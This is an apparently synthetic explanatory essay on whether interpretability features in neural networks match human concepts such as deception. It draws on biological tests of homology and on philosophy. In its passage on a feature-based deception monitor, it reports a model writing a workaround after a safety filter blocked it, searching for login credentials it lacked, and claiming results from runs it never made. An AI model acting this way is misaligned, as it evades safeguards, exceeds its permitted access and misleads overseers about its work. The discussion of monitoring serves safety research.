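# Whether features found inside neural networks are the same as human concepts

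## Features, concepts and what it means for two concepts to be the same

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a neural network has learned by examining its internal activity as well as its output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does some task well. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers will stand for, but researchers often find patterns of activity that match familiar ideas. For example, one pattern is strong when the network processes a face, and another when it processes text about the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers call these patterns features and usually label each one with a human word or phrase. The label does not establish whether the network has the same concept as the people who use the word.

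Some companies already act on the assumption that the labels are roughly right. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, described a feature-based monitor in its April 2026 system card (the safety report for a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers listed worrying concepts, such as deception, and used pairs of contrasting texts to find matching features. They then sampled records of the model at work during the later stages of training and flagged those in which a feature's highest level reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged records into groups, and the researchers discarded groups in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model only reading about the concept or writing a story in which a character mentioned it.

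Someone reading a spy novel is thinking about deception but isn't deceiving anyone. People who use a feature labelled "deception" to monitor a model need to know whether it tracks what they mean by the word, so they first have to decide what they mean. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, which is a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring something about. This excludes mistakes and falsehoods told without intent to mislead. The paper adapts a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, which it can't control. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A dog that whines at the door and then runs off to play may have learned only that whining gets the door open. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will come to believe,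 and would play differently if the opponent seemed likely to see through it. Only the poker player deceives strategically. A language model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice probably belongs with the opossum and the dog.

Some definitions of deception require much less. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), an experiment on a very small language model, counts a factually wrong answer as deception when the prompt asks for a false statement. A model that meets this definition is following instructions. A feature found using such examples could accurately be labeled "deception" under this definition and still be useless for detecting deception like the poker player's.

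### From an input to a feature

The units of a network, its neurons, sit in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. The number that comes out is its activation. In a transformer, the design behind current chatbots, the input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of perhaps thousands of numbers. Every layer then adds something to that vector. The attention part of a layer brings in information from other tokens; the other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, reworks the information at a single token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the running total after layer ℓ, leaving aside a rescaling step, as

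h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the starting vector and every other term is the contribution of one part of one layer. The starting vector for the word "bank" is the same in every sentence. Some layers later, the total at that word can also encode that this bank is a riverbank.

Since the layers work by addition, many researchers suppose that concepts combine by addition too, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives a small example in which the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8]. The network's activity for "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. The two word vectors are directions in the space of possible activity, and each is a feature. A feature is a pattern of activity, in one neuron or along a direction across many, that responds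 to some property of the input.

Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object called features, from single neurons to the nodes of a circuit (the features and weighted connections that together carry out one computation). Another ambiguity matters more when asking whether a feature is the same as a human concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates the vehicle of a representation, which is the activity pattern itself, from its content, which is what the pattern is about. People who report a deception feature have found a vehicle, and "deception" is their hypothesis about its content.

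Barez and colleagues define a feature as belonging to a concept, and require it to predict when that concept is present and to affect how the concept shows up in the model's behaviour. That is a good standard for a finished result, but it would settle by definition what the users of the monitor want to find out. It is safer to use "feature" for the vehicle alone. Barez and colleagues also point out that a network may have concepts for which people have no word. Researchers will label such a feature with the nearest human category, even if the match is poor.

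Researchers find features in three main ways. The oldest is to inspect neurons one at a time. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes a well-known case in which a network trained to classify scenes, such as airfields and hangars, had a neuron that responded to aeroplanes, though it hadn't been trained to identify them. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Similarly, the first number in the toy vectors above goes up for both "dogs" and "jump", so it stands for neither. Researchers are nonetheless using single neurons again, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a language model's MLPs are as sparse a set of features as the more complex alternatives.

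A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activity. The researcher records activity on inputs with and without the property, then fits a weighted sum that tells them apart. For the toy vectors, a probe for "dogs" could multiply the first number by 1.8 and the second by −0.6 and add the results, which gives 3.78 for "dogs jump" and 0 for "jump" alone. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but the network may never compute that sum or anything like it. Probes can also work poorly. Anthropic built one for a model's awareness that it was in a test, by subtracting average activity on ordinary prompts from average activity on prompts that mentioned a test. Its researchers found the probe somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with their other measure of the same thing.

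A probe finds only the properties a researcher thought to look for, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of properties. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features chosen from a large dictionary. The dictionary has to be large because models seem to represent more properties than they have neurons, by letting directions overlap. If a model had only two neurons, and "dogs" and "jump" already had non-overlapping directions, a third direction for "cats" would have to overlap with at least one of them. Training penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and also the total activation of the features. The second penalty pushes most features to zero on any given input. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million entries. The monitor for Claude Mythos Preview used features of this sort, from a layer about two-thirds of the way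 through the model. Such features may not work better than raw activity, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found no clear gain from them in one test of lie detection.

### How a feature gets its label

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so language models do most of the labelling. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe the usual procedure. A language model receives samples of text on which the feature was active and writes a short description of what they have in common. It then predicts, from the description alone, how active the feature will be on other samples. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual activations. This procedure tests what activates the feature, but not how the feature affects the model's output.

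Among the features Ronge and colleagues tested in public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, two have nearly synonymous labels. The layer-18 feature, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", is active on "coffee" and "espresso" and works in German and Japanese as well as English. Amplifying it changes a sentence about the writer's favourite drink from cocktails to coffee. The layer-29 feature, labelled "references to coffee", is active on "coffee shop" and also on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Despite its label, the layer-29 feature seems to concern the letter sequence "coff".

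A feature can be coherent even when its label is wrong. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences that responded just as readily to the exposure of a photograph. They say the feature may combine several human concepts, or the automatic description may be wrong. "The word exposure" would have been a good label for it.

More recent tools write a new sentence for each moment of activity instead of assigning a fixed label. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a natural language autoencoder, a network that describes the activity at one token in words. In one coding session, an early version of the model reported that its new game strategy had won decisively "in my runs", though it had no means of running anything. The tool's description of the activity at those words was that the model was inventing the experiment,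 and the researchers filed the case under "fabrication awareness". A sentence can be far more specific than a label, but it is still a description that one network generates about another. Anthropic had warned in April that a similar tool may make up details, so the word "awareness" needs as much checking as "deception" does.

Much of the checking depends on two ways of interfering with a model. One is steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity while it runs to see how its output changes. For example, adding the "dogs" direction once more to [2.6, 1.5] gives [4.6, 1.2], and the researcher then checks whether the text mentions dogs more often.

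Ablation means removing a feature from a model's activity while it runs. Removing the "dogs" direction leaves [0.6, 1.8]. If the model still writes about dogs, it must have another way to do so.

### Four ways for two concepts to be the same

Even if a feature's label survives testing, the phrase "the same concept" covers several relations that philosophers of mind distinguish.

One way for two concepts to be the same is to have the same reference, meaning that they are about the same thing in the world. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus. Reference is hard to establish from examples, because any set of examples fits more than one concept. The neuron that responds to aeroplanes may, as Räz puts it, be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. In nearly every picture of a hangar, the two descriptions pick out the same things, but only the second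 would fit a shiny pipe with horizontal bars.

Two concepts can also be the same in cognitive significance, which means the thinker takes it as obvious that they are about the same thing. Early astronomers' concepts of Venus seen at dawn and Venus seen at dusk differed in cognitive significance, because astronomers had to discover that both were about the same planet. Sameness of cognitive significance is primarily a relation between one person's concepts. People extend it to conversations, where a listener who hears "beech" normally thinks of beeches straight away, without having to work out which tree the speaker has in mind.

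A conception is the body of beliefs, examples and associations that a person or system connects with a concept. Conceptions change all the time and differ from person to person, so sameness of conception is always a matter of degree. People can communicate without much of it. A botanist and a child, for example, have very different conceptions of beech trees but can still talk to each other about the one in the garden.

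The fourth relation is sameness of causal role, which covers what triggers a concept and what the concept leads to in thought and action. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) makes this half of his account of what it takes for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the network processes instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's function. For example, a part that represents addition is active whenever the network adds, and without it the network fails at sums it used to get right. A part can also match a concept's causal role only in a narrow setting. Freiesleben reports that another philosopher, Boge, calls such a part a functional concept proxy, because it supports the right inferences in certain contexts without capturing what the concept means or how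 it relates to others.

None of the four depends on where a concept came from. Biologists do use origin to distinguish homology (correspondence by descent from the same part in a common ancestor) from analogy (similar function without shared descent).

The concept of a headache shows how much the four can differ when we compare a patient who gets migraines, a doctor who has never had a headache, and a language model that has processed only text.

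The patient and the doctor refer to the same thing. When the patient says "I have a headache", the doctor thinks about the pain in the patient's head, even though she has never had a headache herself. Whether the model also refers to headaches is disputed. On one view, its states concern only the word "headache" and the words that appear around it in text. Some philosophers defend another view, that a machine that takes part in human language can pick up the reference of human words much as the doctor did.

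Two concepts can refer to the same thing but differ in cognitive significance. A doctor knows that "cephalalgia" is medical Greek for headache and treats the two words as obviously about one thing. A patient who reads "cephalalgia" on a form may worry about what it is, so he briefly has two concepts with one reference. The plain word "headache" causes no such trouble between patient and doctor. A researcher can check whether a model uses the two words interchangeably without a hint, which would give evidence about how the model's own states relate to each other. It is much less clear whether anything in the model has the same significance as something in the patient, and it may only make sense to ask this through the word they share.

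The patient, the doctor and the model each have a different conception of a headache. The patient's includes the throbbing, the dark bedroom and the red wine that triggers it. The doctor's includes types, causes, drugs and the warning signs that call for a scan. The model's will include descriptions of throbbing but no memory of it, and is likely to be closer to the doctor's because so much of what people write about headaches is advice.

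The patient's concept differs most in its causal role. Pain triggers it, and he lies down, takes a tablet and cancels dinner. A report triggers the doctor's concept, and she asks how long the pain has lasted and whether light makes it worse. A report also triggers the model's concept, and the model produces more text, quite possibly the same two questions. In responding to a report, the model and the doctor are more alike than the doctor and the patient. They differ in other behaviour, since the doctor can also examine an eye or notice that someone is wincing.

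Whether the model has the same concept of a headache as the patient therefore depends on the criterion. It is disputed whether their concepts share a reference and unclear whether they share cognitive significance, while their conceptions partly match and their causal roles mostly differ. The doctor's concept matches the patient's well in reference and cognitive significance but only moderately in conception and causal role, and most people would say without hesitation that she has the concept.

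### What the users of a deception monitor need

These four relations call for different kinds of evidence about a feature, and a strong result of one kind can leave the other relations unsettled. The inputs that activate a feature bear mainly on reference. Comparisons of which items a person and a model treat as similar bear on conception. Steering, ablation and tracing a feature's connections bear on causal role. A feature's training history bears on reference if history helps determine what a state is about, as some theories hold, and otherwise bears on little. It is hard to think of an interpretability experiment that would measure cognitive significance between a person and a machine.

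A feature labelled "deception" could refer to acts meant to mislead, statements that happen to be false, or text about lying. Telling these apart requires examples that people can confidently label deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has the necessary ones. A model told to play a liar may be deceiving or just playing the part. A prompt intended to make a model lie may instead change what it believes, so that the supposed lie is sincere.

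A person's conception of deception includes related ideas, such as secrets and disclosures. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists features for a deception study, including one labelled "deception and perception", several about secrecy and confidentiality, and three labelled "reveal". A model with many such features, suitably linked, might have a similar conception. But a lawyer who keeps a client's confidence is being secretive without deceiving anyone, so a deception detector that relied on a "secret" feature would flag the lawyer by mistake.

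In one session Anthropic examined, a safety filter stopped Claude Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model wrote a workaround. As it did so, features related to secrecy and policy violation were active, although the text mentioned neither. Anthropic's tool for describing the model's internal activity in words indicated that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. The researchers concluded that the features tracked getting around a check and did not show that the model considered this wrong. If they are right, the features referred to roughly what their labels suggest, but lacked the sense of wrongdoing that most people associate with those words.

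Strengthening a feature does not always produce more of the behaviour its label describes. In another session, the model searched for login credentials it lacked, and a feature labelled as unsafe or risky code was active on and off throughout. When the researchers steered strongly towards the feature, the search largely stopped, often because the model declared the task unsafe and refused to continue. Steering away from the feature also reduced the search, but then the model never considered the risky step and carried on with the task by ordinary means. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature carries a negative connotation along with the idea of the act, much as the thought "this is dangerous" does in people. A very high reading on a monitor may therefore come from a model that is about to refuse.

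Users of the deception monitor could accept a model whose conception of deception seemed strange to them. But they need the model's feature to refer to the same thing as the human concept, or the monitor will raise false alarms on spy novels. They also need the feature to play some of the same causal role, because they want to predict what the model will do next.

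## How biologists tell homology from analogy

Biologists distinguish two kinds of similarity between body parts of different animals. A bat's wing contains much the same bones as a human arm, in the same order, though the arm isn't used for flight. A bat's wing and a butterfly's wing are both used for flight but have little else in common. The British anatomist Richard Owen gave these two relations their standard names, homology and analogy, in 1843. *Homology*, Brigandt's history of the concept, quotes Owen's definitions. An analogue is a part that has the same function as a part in a different animal, and a homologue is the "same organ in different animals under every variety of form and ...". A cow's eye and a fish's eye fit both definitions, but most biologists now reserve "analogy" for parts that work alike without sharing an origin.

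Owen thought homologous parts followed a common plan. In 1859, Charles Darwin explained them by common descent. A mole's digging paw and a porpoise's flipper have matching bones because both animals inherited them from one ancestor, and natural selection then fitted them to different uses. Since then, calling two parts homologous has meant that both derive from the same part in a common ancestor. Separate lineages can also evolve similar features independently, which biologists call convergence, and many analogous parts arose this way.

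Darwin's theory offered a new explanation of homology but no new way to test for it. According to Brigandt, anatomists in the decades after 1859 still identified homologies as they had before, and drew family trees only after identifying them.

### Three eyes and four classical tests

Cows, fish and squid all have camera eyes, in which a lens projects an image onto a retina. The classical tests for homology pair the fish's eye with the cow's, although the eyes of fish and squid might look more alike. Fish and squid both have a ball-shaped lens, which suits life under water, while the cow's is flatter because the front surface of its eye does most of the focusing in air.

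One test is whether two features have the same relative position and connections. The French anatomist Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire noticed that a bone may change its shape and use from species to species but usually keeps the same neighbours, and that the same nerves serve the same muscles. In both cows and fish, six corresponding muscles turn the eye, and the same three nerves control them. The squid's eye muscles don't match these one for one.

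Another criterion is special similarity of composition, meaning likeness in details that the function doesn't explain. In *Homology of process*, DiFrisco and Jaeger trace this refinement to the zoologist Adolf Remane. A shared lens is weak evidence of homology, because any eye that forms a sharp, bright image needs one. But cows and fish also share an arrangement that vision doesn't require. Their light-sensitive cells face away from the light, and the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap that causes a blind spot. A squid's light-sensitive cells face the light and its nerve fibres leave from the back, so it has no blind spot.

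Remane also accepted intermediate forms as evidence. Two parts that look nothing alike can still be homologous if a series of forms connects them and each step passes the other tests. Transitional forms are part of the evidence that bones from the jaw joint of reptiles became small bones in the mammalian ear. A series of vertebrate eyes also connects the fish's eye to the cow's. But the squid's eye becomes simpler and simpler when traced back towards the ancestor it shares with vertebrates, and that ancestor probably had little more than a patch of light-sensitive cells.

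The remaining test, embryonic origin, goes back to the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer, who traced adult organs to the tissue they grew from. The retina of a cow or a fish grows out of the embryo's brain, while a squid's forms from a fold of its skin. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* accordingly lists the camera eyes of squid and octopuses as a case of convergence.

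Knowing that two parts are homologous lets a biologist predict details nobody has checked yet. Someone who had dissected only cows could correctly guess that a fish has a blind spot, but the same guess about a squid would be wrong. An analogy supports few predictions beyond what the shared function requires.

The tests do not always agree as well as they do for eyes. Brigandt describes a nineteenth-century dispute about how fish got their paired fins. Comparisons of adult skeletons suggested that the fins came from gill arches, while evidence from embryos suggested that they came from folds along the flank. Nobody settled the dispute, and many young researchers moved to experimental work. The gut is an even harder case for the embryonic test, because it forms from the roof of the embryonic gut cavity in sharks, the floor in lampreys, and both in amphibians, yet biologists regard it as the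 same organ in all of them.

Brigandt concludes that the embryonic test provides fallible evidence of homology but doesn't hold as a strict rule. Biologists now usually start with a family tree of many species, built from many traits, and ask whether inheritance from a single ancestor best explains which species have a given part.

### A mouse gene that grows a fly's eye

Response to perturbation is not a classical criterion of homology. Owen and Remane only compared specimens. The method of breaking one part of an animal to see what happens to the rest comes from developmental genetics, particularly from Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus, who searched systematically for mutations that disrupt the body segments of fruit fly embryos. *Gene regulatory networks* describes their main finding, that surprisingly few genes can organise a process like segmentation, but cautions that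 what a gene does depends on the system around it.

Experiments on the gene Pax6 illustrate both points. Flies with a damaged copy of eyeless, their version of the gene, have small eyes or none, and damage to Pax6 also disrupts the eyes of mice and people. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on the fly gene in parts of fly larvae that would normally become legs, wings and antennae. Eyes grew there, with facets and full sets of light-sensitive cells. When they did the same with the mouse gene, the flies again grew faceted fly eyes rather than mouse eyes.

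The fly and mouse genes are homologous, since both descend from one ancestral gene, and they are still similar enough for the mouse version to work in place of the fly's. But most biologists conclude that the eyes themselves are not homologous. As Brigandt points out, the compound eyes of insects and the camera eyes of vertebrates didn't evolve from a common ancestral eye. Biologists use the term "deep homology" for cases like this, where homologous genes help to build organs that are not homologous.

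In the fly's leg, the mouse gene acted as a switch, and the fly's own genes built the eye. Other experiments also show that the result depends on the surrounding tissue. Puelles and Garcia-Calero (2026), in *Field Homology in the Brain of Vertebrates*, report that a bead carrying one signalling protein can make an extra cerebellum grow in several parts of an embryo's hindbrain, but not in its spinal cord. A striking response is therefore good evidence of what the tissue can do, but weaker evidence of what the added gene or protein "means". The same caution applies to steering a language model, because the rest of the network produces much of the response.

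### Networks of genes instead of single genes

Biologists cannot reliably identify an organ from a single gene that helps build it. The gene Distal-less helps build butterfly eyespots, starfish tube feet and the limbs of four-legged animals, but *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* notes that no one would call the eyespots and the limbs homologous.

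The evolutionary biologist Günter Wagner proposed judging homology by small networks of genes. What he calls a character identity network is a set of genes that regulate one another and together give a developing part its identity. Signals that depend on a cell's position in the embryo switch the network on, and the network then controls the many genes that build the part. Wagner suggests that both the signals and the building genes can change a great deal in evolution while the network stays much the same. If so, two parts are homologous when they have inherited the same identity network, however different they look.

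The same body part can take different forms in different insects. Butterflies have two pairs of wings. Flies have one pair and, behind it, a pair of small knobs called halteres that help them balance. The fly's haltere and the butterfly's hindwing are the same part, though they look different. The gene Ultrabithorax is active in both, and a fly that lacks this activity in the relevant segment grows a second pair of wings instead of halteres.

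But even a network can change over long periods, as mutations replace one gene with another while the result stays the same. Biologists call this developmental system drift. In *Toward a theory of homology*, James DiFrisco argues that such drift is widespread and partly predictable, for instance from population size and how many genes can substitute for one another. Because of drift, some true homologues would look unrelated to anyone who compared only their genes.

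### What makes two processes the same

DiFrisco and Jaeger respond to drift by comparing how processes behave over time as well as what they consist of. Their main example is the formation of somites, the blocks of tissue in a vertebrate embryo that later become vertebrae, ribs and muscle. Cells at the tail end contain a genetic clock, in which certain genes switch on and off in a regular rhythm. Signals between neighbouring cells keep the clocks in step. As the embryo grows, cells leave the tail region and their clocks slow down and stop, leaving a pattern of stripes that marks out the blocks. Fish, birds and mammals all form somites this way. Yet the sets of genes that oscillate in different species overlap little, and the signals that only coordinate the clocks in zebrafish are needed to start them in mice and chicks.

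They propose six criteria for deciding whether two such processes are homologous:

- **Parts:** the same genes, cells or tissues take part.
- **Outcome:** the processes produce the same structure.
- **Position:** they occur at the same place and time relative to other processes.
- **Dynamics:** the pattern of change over time is the same.
- **Complexity:** the processes are intricate enough that a match is unlikely to be a coincidence.
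- **Transitional forms:** a plausible series of small changes leads from one process to the other.

The criterion of dynamics needs some mathematics. A researcher describes a process with equations for how its quantities change, then looks for attractors, which are the states or repeating cycles that the process settles into from many starting points. For example, let x be the activity of a gene relative to some midpoint, and suppose that it changes at the rate

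dx/dt = c + x − x³

When c is 0, x settles at either −1 or 1, depending on where it starts, so the gene behaves like a switch with an "off" and an "on" position. When c rises above about 0.385, the "off" position disappears and every starting point leads to "on". A different set of genes with a different equation could also have two stable states, one of which disappears as some quantity increases. DiFrisco and Jaeger would say the two sets of genes have the same dynamics. A clock has different dynamics because it settles into a cycle.

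Such equations also help with transitional forms, because they describe what a process could do as well as what it does. Grasshoppers add their segments one after another as the embryo grows, while fruit flies divide the whole embryo almost simultaneously. Models of the genes involved suggest that fairly small changes would turn one method into the other, even though the two seem very different. DiFrisco and Jaeger take this as evidence that both derive from one ancestral process.

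None of the six criteria is necessary or sufficient, and DiFrisco and Jaeger treat every judgement of homology as a hypothesis. Similar dynamics alone do not establish homology. Grasshoppers and crickets make segments with a clock that slows down and stops, much as vertebrates do, but DiFrisco and Jaeger do not regard the two processes as homologous.

These criteria suit neural networks better than tests designed for bones. A skeleton has a limited number of parts with stable neighbours, so an anatomist can match them one by one. Two networks that do the same task may divide the work differently among their neurons, and neuron 512 in one has no particular relation to neuron 512 in the other. Researchers who allow the parts to differ, and check whether they still carry out the same process, at least have a chance of finding what the networks share.

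### The same circuit in birds and mammals?

The longest-running dispute about homology in the brain concerns the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain in all vertebrates. In mammals, much of it is neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers. In birds, pallial neurons form clusters instead, and a large share of them lie in a bulge called the dorsal ventricular ridge. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago. Early neuroanatomists took the missing layers as a sign that birds act mostly by reflex, but research on the intelligence of crows and parrots has since made that view hard to defend.

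In the neocortex, sensory information comes through a relay station called the thalamus to neurons in layer 4. These pass it to neurons in layers 2 and 3, which combine it with other information, and neurons in layers 5 and 6 send the result to other parts of the brain. In the 1960s Harvey Karten, a neuroanatomist at MIT, traced the wiring of pigeon brains and found a similar chain of input, integrating and output neurons in the bird's ridge, arranged in separate clusters instead of layers. Using the test of connections, he concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from their common ancestor.

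Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, later applied the embryonic test and reached the opposite conclusion. The neocortex grows from the dorsal region of the embryonic pallium. The bird's ridge grows mainly from the ventral region, which in mammals produces parts of the amygdala and of the cortex that handles smell. Puelles reasoned that circuits from different embryonic regions must have evolved separately. According to Quanta Magazine, each camp kept using its own method for decades.

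Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 brought the two kinds of evidence together. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied chicks, mice and geckos using birthdating, which involves injecting an embryo with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. Neurons that form soon afterwards keep this label, so researchers can later see where neurons of a given age ended up.

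The neurons formed in a different order in the two animals. In the chick's ridge, the neurons that receive input from the thalamus form first. In the mouse, other cortical neurons form before the input neurons of layer 4, and the integrating neurons of layers 2 and 3 form last. The chick also has a second structure with a similar three-part circuit, the hyperpallium, which grows from the same embryonic region as the neocortex and so seemed a better candidate for homology. But in the hyperpallium, the time a neuron formed did not predict its role. Geckos had one circuit that formed in a mouse-like order and another in a chick-like order, although Rueda-Alaña and colleagues had only two or three gecko embryos for each stage, too few for statistical tests.

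They also used single-cell RNA sequencing, which shows which genes are active in each cell. They pooled 3,123 early-forming neurons from the chick with 3,123 from the mouse, and software grouped the cells by gene activity. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, each came almost entirely from one species. None of the four groups of inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, did. The inhibitory neurons seem to have changed little since the common ancestor, while most of the excitatory neurons, which carry information through the circuit, have diverged.

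Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found the same contrast in a much larger sample. They sequenced about 92,000 cells from adult chickens and 142,000 from embryos at eight stages, and compared the adult cells with those of mice and lizards. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory neuron types had a clear match in the mouse. The excitatory neurons where input enters the ridge most resembled mouse neurons that handle smell, not the layer 4 neurons that Karten's scheme would suggest. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Fernando García-Moreno was a senior author of both.

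The chicken atlas also showed, unexpectedly, that some neurons in the hyperpallium are almost indistinguishable from neurons in the nidopallium, which makes up most of the ridge. The two structures grow from different embryonic regions, and their neurons differ for most of development. Yet for cell types found in both places, Zaremba and colleagues found no significant difference in which stretches of DNA were open for use. The adult cells seem to keep little trace of where they came from, so a researcher who compared only adult cells, however precisely, could get their origin wrong.

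One match between excitatory neurons in birds and mammals does recur: neurons in the chicken's mesopallium, another part of the pallium, resemble neurons deep in the mammalian cortex. Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues also found this match by comparing the stretches of DNA that control gene activity in each cell type, in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, the third of the *Science* papers. Biologists disagree about what the match means, or at least have become more careful about it. The abstract of the 2024 preprint of the chicken atlas called it a "previously unknown homology", but the abstract of the final version, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, mentions only similar gene expression.

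### Why the experts still disagree

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues think it likely that the circuits evolved separately and converged, but they say their methods can't definitively rule out homology. Their argument depends heavily on the openly stated assumption that homologous circuits should develop in equivalent ways. The vertebrate gut is a clear example of a homologous structure that doesn't. They acknowledge that the common ancestor may already have had the circuit, which then survived while its development changed. They consider this less plausible because no other brain circuit that biologists regard as homologous differs so much in how it forms. Earlier work with the same birthdating method had also found that the circuitry of the cerebellum forms in a closely conserved order across species. That comparison is probably their best argument, since it shows that the method can detect a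 shared timetable where there is one.

The new data didn't reconcile the two camps. Maria Tosches, who studies brain evolution at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles had been right. Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the findings were closer to Karten's ideas. García-Moreno said that neither was wrong.

Puelles has since restated his position with Garcia-Calero, arguing that brain parts are homologous if they grow from the same region of a shared body plan, even if the adult parts look different and connect differently. They distrust similar wiring as evidence because it can come from adaptation to similar needs. Their critics, the neurobiologists Georg Striedter and Glenn Northcutt, hold that homology in the embryo and homology in the adult are separate questions, since the same adult organ can develop in different ways. The map of embryonic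 regions also remains contested. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* describes a continuing debate about how many divisions the pallium has and how they correspond across vertebrates.

Part of the dispute disappears once people say which level they mean. Birds and mammals inherited the pallium as a whole, many of the genes that build it, and most of its types of inhibitory neuron. The hyperpallium and the neocortex grow from corresponding embryonic regions, though their neurons form by different rules. The three-step sensory circuit probably arose by convergence. Whether the bird's ridge is homologous to the neocortex therefore depends on the level, just as a bird's wing and a bat's wing are homologous as forelimbs but not as wings. Some disagreement would remain, because Karten's test and Puelles's test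 give different results for the circuit itself, and biologists don't agree on which should count for more.

Claims about neural networks also need to specify a level, such as a single feature, a circuit or the behaviour of the whole model. The biologists' criteria are useful even if we don't know whether a model and a person have anything like common descent, because each criterion suggests something to measure. An analogue of the human concept of deception might be good enough for a deception monitor, provided that its users rely only on properties that the shared function requires.

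| Criterion | Test on a network | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Relative position and connections | Trace which features activate this one and which it activates, then compare these links with those of the human concept | Separate systems can arrive at similar wiring, as birds and mammals probably did |
| Special similarity of composition | Compare which items the model and people treat as alike, and look for shared oddities that the task doesn't require | Any good solution to the task will share the useful details |
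| Intermediate forms | Follow the feature through a series of related models or through checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved during training | A smooth series between two models doesn't connect either of them to a person |
| Embryonic origin | Find out when the feature appears in training, and from what data and earlier features | The same result can form by different routes, like the vertebrate gut |
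| Same parts | Try to match individual neurons or directions | Parts can change while the process stays the same |
| Same outcome | Compare the behaviour that follows when the feature and the human concept are active | Analogues also share outcomes |
| Same dynamics | Follow how the activity changes from layer to layer and from token to token | Crickets and vertebrates both make segments with a clock |
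| Complexity | Count how many independent details match | Simple patterns often match by chance |
| Response to perturbation (from developmental genetics) | Steer or ablate the feature and compare the effects with those the human concept would predict | The rest of the network shapes the response, as the fly's tissue did with the mouse gene |

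## Philosophical arguments about whether a model can share a human concept

Philosophers disagree about what makes a concept of dogs refer to dogs. Some point to its relations with other concepts, some to its function, and some to the language spoken by the person who has it. Each theory gives a different reason to think that a language model could share a human concept.

### Sameness by structure

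In the late 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a similarity space. One of his illustrations is a space of faces, with dimensions for properties such as the width of the nose. Every face has a location in the space, and faces that look alike are close together. The activity of a layer in a neural network is also a point in a space, with one dimension for each neuron, so Churchland hoped to find meanings there. His argument runs roughly as follows:

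1. What a concept means depends on its position relative to other concepts in a similarity space.
2. Corresponding concepts can occupy corresponding positions in the spaces of two different minds or networks.
3. So two different minds or networks can share concepts.

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that positions in two spaces correspond only if the spaces have the same dimensions. Someone who places dogs by size and speed can't compare positions with someone who places them by loyalty and smell. To show that two dimensions are the same, we would have to know that they have the same meaning, but the theory was supposed to explain what having the same meaning is.

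Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that there is no need to match the networks' dimensions, because we can compare the distances between their representations. Suppose a network with two neurons represents red as [0, 0], yellow as [3, 0] and blue as [0, 4]. The distances between these points are 3, 4 and 5. If a network with three neurons represents the same colours as [1, 1, 1], [1, 1, 7] and [1, 9, 1], the distances are 6, 8 and 10. The two sets of distances have a correlation of 1, the highest possible, although the networks have different numbers of dimensions.

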